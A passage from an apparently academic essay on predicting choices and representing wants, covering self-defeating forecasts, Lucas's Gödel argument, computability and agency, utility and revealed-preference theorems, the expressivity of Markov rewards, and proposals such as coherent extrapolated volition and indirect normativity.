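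The woman at the buttons has no fixed point because her response jumps from 1 to 0 when the prediction changes from 0 to 1, with nothing in between. Scriven pointed out that an electorate's response may jump too. Suppose a candidate has 52 per cent support, but 5 per cent of voters will desert him if a poll predicts that he will win. Any forecast above 50 per cent lowers his support to 47, and any other forecast leaves it at 52, so no published figure can be right. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Henshel (1995) is among the critics who doubt that social responses are smooth enough for the theorem to apply often. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

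*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops the assumption of smoothness. It shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated, so that events she gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and still have the worst possible score once the effects of her forecasts are counted. Calibration is therefore a weak test of a forecaster who can influence what happens. The turnout forecast, like Buckle's statistics, also does not tell us whether any particular person will vote.

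### Lucas, Gödel and free will

The arguments so far don't rule out a machine that predicts people without telling them its predictions. John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, tried to show that no machine could fully match a mind. His paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) starts from the theorem Gödel had proved thirty years earlier.

Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines, and he thought this removed the threat that mechanical determinism had posed to free will since Newton. He considered a machine that prints arithmetical truths by following a fixed system of rules, F. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly if F never proves it. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to denying G, and F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it never proves G, and G is true. Lucas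 argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, while the machine can never print it. A better machine would have a different G, but the mathematician could see that this one is true too. Lucas developed the argument in his book *The Freedom of the Will* (1970).

The standard reply is that the mathematician has proved only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional statement too. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this reply to a similar argument in 1960. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas therefore has to claim that people know something about their own reasoning that the machine cannot prove about its rules.

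That may be reasonable for a short list of axioms. But if F is supposed to match a mathematician, it has to contain whatever rules lie behind everything he would ever assert, and he has never seen those rules. Even experts can be wrong about rules they wrote themselves. Gottlob Frege wrote axioms from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, and he trusted them until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

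Lucas answered that people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs give something up, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. But a program can also withdraw a statement when it finds a conflict, and being willing to correct mistakes doesn't guarantee that none remain. C. H. Whiteley (1962) showed that Lucas faces a similar limit with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Turing had already made the more general point in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines.

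Even if Lucas were right about arithmetic, that would not show that anyone has free will. A machine that could never print G might still predict the daughter's resignation, because the resignation isn't a theorem. And a mind that no Turing machine can match could still follow deterministic laws, if those laws were uncomputable, so the worry about determinism would remain.

### Whether an agent will ever choose something

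Another argument starts from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that uses H to predict whether D itself will stop and then does the opposite. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. Dorst notes that D has the same structure as the contrapredictive box.

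Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, applies this result to agents to show that no method can always determine whether an agent that starts in a given state will ever do a particular thing, such as press a button. An agent could run any program and be set to press the button if the program stops. Anyone with a method that always worked for such agents could use it to find out whether any program stops, which Turing proved is impossible.

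Turing's result rules out any single method that works in every case, but it doesn't show that any particular choice is unpredictable. For one agent in one starting state, the answer is either yes or no, so a program that prints the correct answer exists, even if nobody knows which answer that is.

The argument also requires asking whether a person will "ever" do something, with no time limit. Most questions about people have a deadline. If the question is whether the daughter will resign by 31 March, and some program can simulate her, we can run the simulation until it reaches that date and check whether she has resigned. That run always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

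Even without a deadline, whether an agent will ever press the button is decidable if its memory is limited. A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible states. If nothing from outside disturbs it, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so if it hasn't pressed the button by then, it never will. Azadi accepts that such questions are decidable for simpler machines, and avoids the problem by letting the agent use its surroundings as a Turing machine's tape. The daughter could likewise write things down when she ran out of memory, but her paper and lifespan are limited. Azadi lists finite resources among the framework's unresolved problems.

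Azadi also claims that, by Rice's theorem, the result extends to every non-trivial fact about how an agent behaves. Under that theorem, no general method can decide whether the function a program computes has some property, unless all such functions have it or none do. But many questions about a program are not only about the function it computes. For example, we can always find out whether a program takes more than 100 steps on a given input by running it for 101 steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral. This may be decidable for some traits and undecidable for others.

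### Processes without a shortcut

Even a question about what a process will do by a fixed time may take as long to answer as the events take to happen, if the process is computationally irreducible. Peter's decision may have been irreducible in this way for Paul, who tries to predict it in Bergson's example.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram made the idea well known with simple rules for rows of cells. In one of them, Rule 110, every cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if the three cells read 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from a single 1, with 0s on either side, the rule produces

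1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001

and so on, with each new row extending one place further to the left. Matthew Cook proved that with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

No one has found a general way to compute the millionth row of such a pattern without computing the rows before it. But some features are easy to predict. If the pattern starts from a single 1, the leftmost 1 after a million steps is a million places to the left of its start, because the edge moves one place at every step. Similarly, it may be impossible to calculate every firing of the daughter's neurons faster than they fire, but a colleague could still predict her resignation from her silence about next year's projects. Irreducibility also cannot show that a will is beyond computing, because Rule 110 is itself a computation.

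Azadi nevertheless makes irreducibility the basis of agency. In Azadi's account, an autonomous agent has inner states that its immediate surroundings don't fix, acts partly from its own internal logic, and senses and changes its environment. Azadi argues that to achieve arbitrary goals, such an agent must be able to do whatever a Turing machine can, and so must be capable of irreducible computation. But a heating controller with a timer seems to meet all three conditions, and it can't run arbitrary programs. The argument therefore depends mostly on the requirement that an agent be able to achieve arbitrary goals, and it isn't clear that people meet it.

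The formal definition of irreducibility has a more serious fault. It takes the length of the shortest program that turns an input into the output, and requires that length to keep up with the number of steps the process takes. But a program doesn't get longer because it runs for longer. Rule 110 fits in a sentence, and the instruction to apply it a million times is hardly longer than the instruction to apply it ten times. By this definition Rule 110, which Azadi uses as an example of irreducibility, is not irreducible, and neither is any other fixed procedure whose running time can grow without limit. Program length is the wrong measure because short instructions can take years to carry out, as those in Rivest's puzzle did.

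Azadi then says that no AI system can have genuine agency, however complex it is, and cites Jaeger as having demonstrated this. But the computers that run AI systems can do whatever a Turing machine can, within the limits of their memory. If this ability were the foundation of agency, some AI systems would have agency too, so Azadi's claim requires a different foundation. Azadi adds further requirements, among them that an agent must harness energy to maintain itself and act in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand. Jaeger had already made these biological arguments, and the theorems do not strengthen them.

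The physicist Seth Lloyd draws a more modest conclusion from similar mathematics. As Ismael reports his argument, people think they are free because no general method can predict their decisions with less work than it takes to make them. Ismael replies that the real obstacle is a person's ability to defy a prediction, not the lack of a fast one. If the daughter had a program that predicted her decision in a second, she could read the prediction and do the opposite.

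### Appeals to quantum physics

On most interpretations of quantum physics, the past does not fix the outcome of every quantum event. Scriven suggested that a person who wanted to avoid prediction could let a quantum randomiser choose for her. With n options, a predictor would then have only a 1 in n chance of being right. Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this makes her only as unpredictable as anything else in physics. Using a randomiser doesn't make the choice any more hers, and a simulation could choose at random with the same probabilities.

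Robert Kane, an American philosopher who rejected compatibilism, gave chance a more limited role. In his theory, chance matters when someone is torn between two courses and has reasons for each, so that she acts for a reason whichever she chooses. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, object that Kane leaves the physics vague. They also argue that any agent needs some non-quantum machinery. Someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus has to imagine the same rainy morning twice, once for each option, and so must copy her picture of the world. In quantum theory, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. Even with perfect copies, a purely quantum system could not reliably compare the results and carry out the best action. Their argument doesn't exclude quantum effects in a brain that also has non-quantum parts.

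The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose went further than Kane. He used Gödel's theorem, much as Lucas had, to argue that conscious understanding is not computable, and he suggested that the uncomputable step happens when a quantum state collapses. The Gödel argument is his main reason for expecting such a step, so the objections to Lucas apply to him too. Current quantum physics includes no such step. Fox points out that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Penrose therefore needs a new theory of collapse, and no experiment has yet confirmed the one he proposes.

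## Theorems about writing wants as a single number

An observer who could predict the daughter's every choice might still be unable to write down what she wants. Skira's formula assigns a number to each combination of work and care, so it assumes her wants fit on a single scale. Economists have proved what conditions a person's preferences must meet for such a scale to exist, and computer scientists have recently proved a similar theorem about machines that learn from rewards.

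### From a ranking to numbers

Two conditions are enough for numbers to represent a person's preferences over a short list of options. Her preferences must be complete, so that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. She can then put the options in order, and any numbers that follow that order represent her preferences. If the daughter ranks resigning above part-time work and part-time work above full-time work, she can be assigned the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for these options, or 900, 2 and 1, because only the order matters.

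When there are infinitely many options, a preference may have no utility function. Suppose someone always prefers the option with more hours of care, however small the difference, and considers money only when the hours are equal. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents this preference if hours and money can each take any value on a continuous scale. Each number of hours would need its own stretch of the number line, from its value with little money to its value with a lot, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more possible numbers of hours than there are fractions. A program could still follow the rule by storing two numbers for each option, so a formula may capture a preference even when a single number can't.

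### Numbers for gambles

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem by considering gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. It requires four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires of the person |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Her preferences never run in a circle |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when everything else in the two gambles is the same |
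| Continuity | If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B |

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, because both coins are equally likely to give chocolate.

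If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be given a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Suppose the daughter's first choice is a year's paid leave, her second is to resign, and her last is to stay in her job full time. We give leave the value 1 and full-time work the value 0. Suppose she must either resign or apply for leave, and would have to stay full time if her employer refused. We ask how likely approval would have to be before she would apply. If she says 70 per cent, resigning has the value 0.7. Now suppose she could apply with a 50 per cent chance of success and still resign if refused. That is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so she should prefer it to an 80 per cent chance of leave where refusal means staying full time, which is worth 0.8.

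The relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are now meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Values of 10, 17 and 20 would work as well as 0, 0.7 and 1.

The theorem gives a numerical representation of her preferences, but it doesn't describe a mechanism in her head. She chooses as if she were calculating averages, though she may never have calculated one. The 0.7 assigned to resigning doesn't explain her choice either, since it is derived from what she would accept in exchange for resigning. The same caution applies when researchers fit utilities to a language model's answers.

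The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom in 1953 with a pair of choices. Most people would rather have a million for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of five million over an 11 per cent chance of one million. If we write u(1) and u(5) for the values of one and five million, and give nothing the value 0, the first choice requires

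u(1) > 0.1 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), and therefore 0.11 u(1) > 0.1 u(5)

The second requires 0.1 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), so no numbers fit both.

### Wants read off from purchases

People rarely tell economists how they feel about gambles, but their purchases can be recorded. Economists who study revealed preference ask whether any utility function could have produced a given record of purchases. Suppose a woman buys only bread and cheese and shops twice, at different prices.

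| Price of bread | Price of cheese | What she buys | What she spends | Cost of her other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 bread, 1 cheese | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 bread, 4 cheese | 9 | 6 |

On the first trip, she bought 4 loaves and 1 piece of cheese, when the same money would have bought 1 loaf and 4 pieces of cheese, plus three more pieces of cheese. If she prefers more to less, she must prefer the basket she bought to 1 loaf and 4 pieces of cheese. On the second trip, she bought 1 loaf and 4 pieces of cheese, when she could have had the first basket plus three more loaves, so she must have the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the amounts of bread and cheese fits both trips.

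The general rule, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, also forbids longer circles of this kind. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases obeys the rule, some utility function fits all of it.

Afriat also proposed a score for people who break the rule. We shrink every budget by the same proportion before asking what else the person could have afforded, and find the smallest cut that removes every contradiction. The score is the fraction of the budget that remains, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The woman's contradiction disappears only when each budget falls from 9 to 6, because the other basket would then use up the whole budget. Her score is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67.

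Real people usually do better. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each, in which they divided points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange. The participants knew that a computer would pick one account at random to pay out. Their average score was 0.881. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers controlled for income and education.

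Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, ran a similar experiment with 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, whose consistency scores averaged 0.941. They also scored the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months, and those scores averaged 0.946. But the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, so people who were more consistent in the experiment were no more likely to be consistent in the shop.

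The supermarket scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's pattern of spending among her own budgets thousands of times, and counted her as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. In the experiment 77 per cent passed this test, but in the supermarket only 23 per cent did. This may be partly because a single utility function has to cover two years of shopping, and people want different food in July and January.

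A high score doesn't prove that someone is pursuing anything sensible. A person who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even though the second account would often have paid more with the same chance of winning. A sensible person would not care which account was which, so Choi and colleagues combined each person's record with a copy that swapped the two accounts. The average score fell to 0.733.

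In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) used three accounts and 50 choices to test all the axioms together. Only 16.1 per cent of participants fitted some utility function perfectly, and none fitted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory perfectly. With a more lenient pass mark of 0.95, 63.1 per cent fitted some utility function, but only 28 per cent fitted one that also avoided plainly inferior gambles, and 16.1 per cent fitted one that satisfied independence as well. Many economists responded to Allais by dropping independence and keeping the other axioms, but for most of these participants, violating independence was the smaller fault.

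Every participant who failed the basic test contradicted herself directly at least once, as the woman with the bread and cheese does. A theory that allows preferences to run in circles would therefore not help explain their choices. We would expect direct reversals both from people who make slips and from people who have no settled preference between the two baskets.

### Two careers and a small raise

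In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argues that preferences can be incomplete even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy judges that neither is better. If the two were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law better. But it seems that law might still not be better after the raise. So law is neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good.

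The daughter could apply the same test to herself. If her job and her mother's care had exactly the same number, any raise would end her sleepless nights, but an extra ten euros a month surely would not.

One reply is that she is simply ignorant. Perhaps one career is better and she can't tell which, so she can't tell whether the raise makes up the difference. Chang answers that a person may find that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She has tasted both, so it is hard to see what she doesn't know. Chang admits that a sceptic could accept this about drinks and still blame ignorance in the case of careers. The sceptic has a point about the daughter, who has not yet spent a year looking after her mother. She may be like the lover in Dreyfus's example,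 who learned what he needed only by finding it.

Another reply is that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. The legal career is clearly worse at a very low salary and clearly better at a very high one, but no single dollar in between makes the difference. Chang has since agreed that the argument about the raise cannot rule this out by itself. She also thinks that the careers can be compared, by a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". To show this, she imagines a chain of sculptors from a very bad one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor. If no such small improvement can make a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him, then Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Elson objects in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that "comparable" is also vague. If so, the chain argument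 may be no better than the argument that a heap of sand always remains a heap because removing one grain never makes a difference.

In an invented example, a person weighs income and interest in two ways and has no settled view about which is right. She may have a definite preference that she doesn't know, or her preference may be vague or incomplete. Which explanation is right matters less for writing down her wants. If she doesn't know her preference, a single number still describes it. If it is vague or incomplete, a formula can use several numbers.

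| How she weighs things | Law | Law with the raise | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by income | 6 | 6.1 | 5 |
| Mostly by interest | 4 | 4.1 | 7 |

Suppose she prefers one option to another only if it scores higher in both rows. She then prefers law with the raise to law without it, but has no preference between philosophy and either of them. This two-row rule represents her wants better than a single number would, but it doesn't predict which career she will choose. Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory without completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, in 1962.

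### Choosing against one's own advantage

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that economists used one ranking to stand for a person's choices, her welfare and her view of what she ought to do. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her ill is acting from sympathy, since she will feel better if she succeeds. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse, but she tries to stop it because she thinks it is wrong, she is acting from commitment.

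Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first boy has got what he wanted. This reply is fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness but wanted the large one.

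Chernyshevsky explained the man at his sick friend's bedside entirely by sympathy, but sympathy may not explain the daughter's choice. She might expect to be happier at work, with a good nurse looking after her mother, and resign because she once promised to provide that care herself. A utility function could still fit her choices, because someone who always keeps her promises can have complete and transitive preferences. But the function would assign its highest number to an act she expects to make her worse off, so it couldn't be used to measure her welfare. Sen suggested representing such a person by several rankings and a ranking of those rankings, much as Frankfurt added desires about desires.

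Commitment can also produce choices that look inconsistent. In a later example of Sen's, a guest takes an apple when two are left in the bowl but takes nothing when only one is left. Her preference between an apple and nothing therefore depends on how many apples there are.

### Describing the options again

An economist can easily make the guest's choices consistent by describing her options more finely. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so they are different options and can have different numbers. The choices of Allais's choosers can be consistent too, if getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than getting nothing when no million was guaranteed.

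The problem is that this works for any set of choices. The woman with the bread and cheese becomes consistent if we treat Monday's bread and Tuesday's bread as different goods. If every occasion counts as a new option, nobody faces the same options twice, so no choice can conflict with another. We could then give the value 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. These values would fit anyone's choices, wise or erratic, but would predict none of them. Rational egoism had the same fault when it counted every act as an advantage to the person who did it.

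Some redescriptions are still worth making. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule allows the redescription of the last apple but not of Tuesday's bread. But somebody has to judge which preferences are rational before the theorem can be applied, just as somebody had to say which acts Taylor's strong evaluator would call cowardly. A more practical test is whether the new description predicts anything else. If the guest is being polite about apples, she should also leave the last biscuit, and we can check whether she does.

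### Goals as accumulated reward

Engineers who train machines by reward face the same problem. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. This signal is usually a Markov reward, which depends only on the machine's current situation and action, not on its history.

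The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a list of the right action for every situation. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can then give +1 for the listed action and −1 for any other. This is the machine version of giving 1 to whatever a person does, and it requires the designer to know the right action for every situation before training starts.

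Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that the hypothesis fails for some other goals. In one example, a machine on a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the machine's situation is just its position on the grid, no Markov reward makes those four ways of behaving better than all the others.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose a robot comes to two junctions, one after the other, and should turn the same way at both. At the first junction, its reward is *a* for turning left and *b* for turning right. At the second, its reward is *c* for turning left and *d* for turning right.

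| Turns | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a + c |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d |
| Left, right | No | a + d |
| Right, left | No | b + c |

The two acceptable routes together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of numbers by the designer can make each acceptable route earn more than each unacceptable one.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviour in very small environments. Under almost every condition they tried, no Markov reward could express some of these sets. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or proving that none exists.

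But the designer can easily fix the robot's problem by including the turn it has just made in its situation, then rewarding it at the second junction for repeating that turn. The example shows a limit of rewards without memory, but the goal itself is easy to compute.

### The exact conditions

Bowling and colleagues found exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express, if goals are preferences over histories, meaning sequences of what the machine observes and does. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which concerns time. If two possible futures begin with the same extra step, that step may shrink the difference between them or cancel it, but may not reverse it. The value of a history is then

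u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is the first step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the rest still counts. If the step earns 2, γ is 0.5 and the rest is worth 6, the whole history is worth 5. The robot's goal breaks the fifth axiom because turning left at the second junction is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn.

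Without the fifth axiom, a reward can still express any preferences that satisfy the other four, as long as it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the value of the history with that step minus its value without it. A step's reward can then depend on everything that came before it, as the value of the final digit did in the example of a very short life. This requires remembering the history, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited machine might be unable to compute such a reward.

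Goals with a fixed limit cause more serious trouble. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping the overall chance of an accident at or below 1 per cent. Plan A has a 1 per cent chance of an accident and earns 10, and plan B has a 2 per cent chance and earns 20, so the company prefers A. Now the company decides to toss a coin each morning and leave the taxis in the garage on tails, when they earn nothing and can't have an accident. With the coin toss, A has a half per cent chance of an accident and earns 5 on average, while B has a 1 per cent chance and earns 10. The company now prefers B, which breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that goals with such limits don't always count as goals in their sense. Their position is consistent, but people do set limits like this, so the definition leaves out some of what people ordinarily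 mean by a goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies other difficult cases, including goals that combine several aims and goals that are sensitive to risk.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a designer who writes down a Markov reward has already assumed completeness, which rules out incomparable outcomes. If Chang is right about the two careers, a machine trained on such a reward would be pursuing a more complete ranking of outcomes than many people have. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that living things pursue goals of another kind. A bacterium regulates its temperature, its acidity and its search for food within its own lifetime, but the goal these serve operates across generations. The paper finds difficulties for the reward hypothesis at both levels.

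The most recent work focuses more on what a reward stands for than on the axioms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates the notation for writing a goal from the assumptions that connect that notation to preferences. It describes other possible assumptions as largely unexplored, especially for rewards that depend on more than the present moment.

One such assumption is about who holds the preferences. Bowling and colleagues first prove their theorem for a machine's own preferences, then extend it to those of a designer who wants the machine to do something. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, so a taxi's reward could represent its owner's wants perfectly even if the taxi wanted nothing.

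## Attempts to define or infer what a person wants

An engineer who knows how to express a client's wants as a reward still has to find out what those wants are. She can ask the client, work out what the client would say after more thought, or watch what the client does. The trouble with asking is an old theme in stories about wishes.

### Wishes that come true

In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a soldier gives Mr White a dried paw that grants three wishes. White asks for two hundred pounds to finish paying for his house. The next day, a man from the factory where White's son works tells the family that the son has died in the machinery and that the firm will pay them two hundred pounds. White gets exactly what he asked for, but he had not added that his son should live, because he never imagined that the wish could lead to his son's death.

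In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), a novel by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, a golden sphere grants only a person's innermost wishes. Red Schuhart, a smuggler, reaches it by letting a young man die in a trap, but then can't put what he wants into words. He begs the sphere to look into his soul and work it out, insisting that he can't possibly want anything bad. Andrei Tarkovsky's film *Stalker* (1979), for which the Strugatskys wrote the script, is less hopeful. A guide called Porcupine, who was to blame for his brother's death, enters a room that grants a visitor's deepest wish. He becomes rich and hangs himself within a week. Another character concludes that Porcupine had asked for his brother back but deep down had wanted money more, and then refuses to enter the room himself.

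White's wish goes wrong because words leave out most of what a person wants, while Porcupine's goes wrong because a person might not endorse his deepest desires. Porcupine is in a similar position to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and a machine that accurately measured his desires and satisfied the strongest would have treated him no better than the room did.

### What the words leave out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) replaced the magic in the first kind of story with a mechanism. His imagined "Outcome Pump" resets time repeatedly until an outcome occurs without triggering a reset. The user sets how likely each outcome is to trigger one. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes, throwing her body high into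 the air.

For example, suppose that without the device, a fireman carrying her thirty metres away was a hundred times more likely than an explosion throwing her a hundred metres. Suppose also that the device lets through one in a million of the futures where she ends up thirty metres away, and one in a hundred of those where she ends up a hundred metres away. With the device, the explosion is a hundred times more likely than the rescue.

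If the man forbids explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. He would also have to mention burns, her state of mind, and how much he would sacrifice to save her. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. He thought a very long but finite message could describe every judgement a person would make. So he agreed with Dostoevsky's narrator that short lists of human advantages leave things out, but not that every formula must. He assumed that a brain's judgements have a finite description, which Bergson and Jaeger would dispute.

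A fireman who heard "Get my mother out!" would not need the rest spelled out, because he already shares the wants that the words leave out. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people had misread his essay as a claim that AI could not understand human values. He had meant that a great deal would have to go into a machine before it *wanted* what we want. A large language model can easily explain why the man asking for his mother's rescue would not want the building blown up, but that doesn't show what the model itself would pursue.

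### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to specify people's wishes without listing them. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred chose A, but in a sense he wants B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. His extrapolated volition is what he would want if he were better informed and had thought more clearly and for longer. Yudkowsky applied this idea to humankind as a whole, asking what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

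Knowing more leads Fred to the right box, and thinking faster might show him an easier way to get what he wants. The third condition deals with Porcupine's problem. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The thought of killing Steve would horrify that person, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, however strong the hatred is. He adds the condition about growing up together because people develop their views in company, and he doesn't want to extrapolate someone who has reflected alone.

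Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he didn't. The man with the cakes is muddled whenever the planners make a recommendation. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. When spread and distance are large, Yudkowsky would use the extrapolation more readily to forbid things than to require them. If our wiser successors would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, we have a fair reason not to destroy it, though not much reason to fill our lives with it.

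Yudkowsky also held that if a machine learned to predict people successfully, and predicted that they would not want a mere machine to predict them, it should stop. The machine would have to count the underground man's defiance among the wishes it respected.

But he did not explain how to carry out the extrapolation, which he called "something complicated". The phrase "if we knew more" describes a goal for a programmer but cannot be run as a program. He also wrote that the essay had gone out of date within two days. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) restated the proposal under the same title and still listed areas that the proposal left underspecified.

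### A definition that nobody has to compute

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying how to find out what is good instead of saying what it is. In the version given in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define this value precisely by replacing the idealised reflection with a particular hypothetical computation.

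1. Researchers record a person's brain, or her responses to what she sees and hears. H is the simplest mathematical model that fits the record.
2. T is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory, such as a Turing machine with a tape for input.
3. In the hypothetical situation, H has the use of T. The modelled person can run any program, give herself pleasant surroundings, simulate colleagues, and think for as long as she likes.
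4. When she has finished, she produces an output, and this output is U. Christiano had in mind a single number, which a real AI would try to make as high as possible. She could work it out by simulating the AI and judging what it did.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The definition fixes *n* exactly, although nobody could count that many primes. A machine might draw conclusions about U without running the computation, such as that torturing people would make U low.

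A reader discussing Christiano's *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* explained how this could fail. Suppose we replace the brain record in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is calculated from the record but can't feasibly be turned back into it, and add an instruction to search all possible records for one that gives that hash. If only one does, U is the same number as before, but nobody could tell from the definition that U has anything to do with torture. The reply was that the machine could ask people, or learn from them how they predict one another. That seems reasonable, but the machine would then be relying on ordinary knowledge of people rather than on the formula. Like the answer to Rivest's puzzle, a person's wishes could have an exact definition that doesn't help anyone find them in practice.

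*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised handing the question to simulated people rather than the reflection itself. This is true, but he did so deliberately, because he feared a catastrophe from AI and wanted to leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Because his definition hands the question over in this way, it represents a person's wants only if H simulates that person faithfully.

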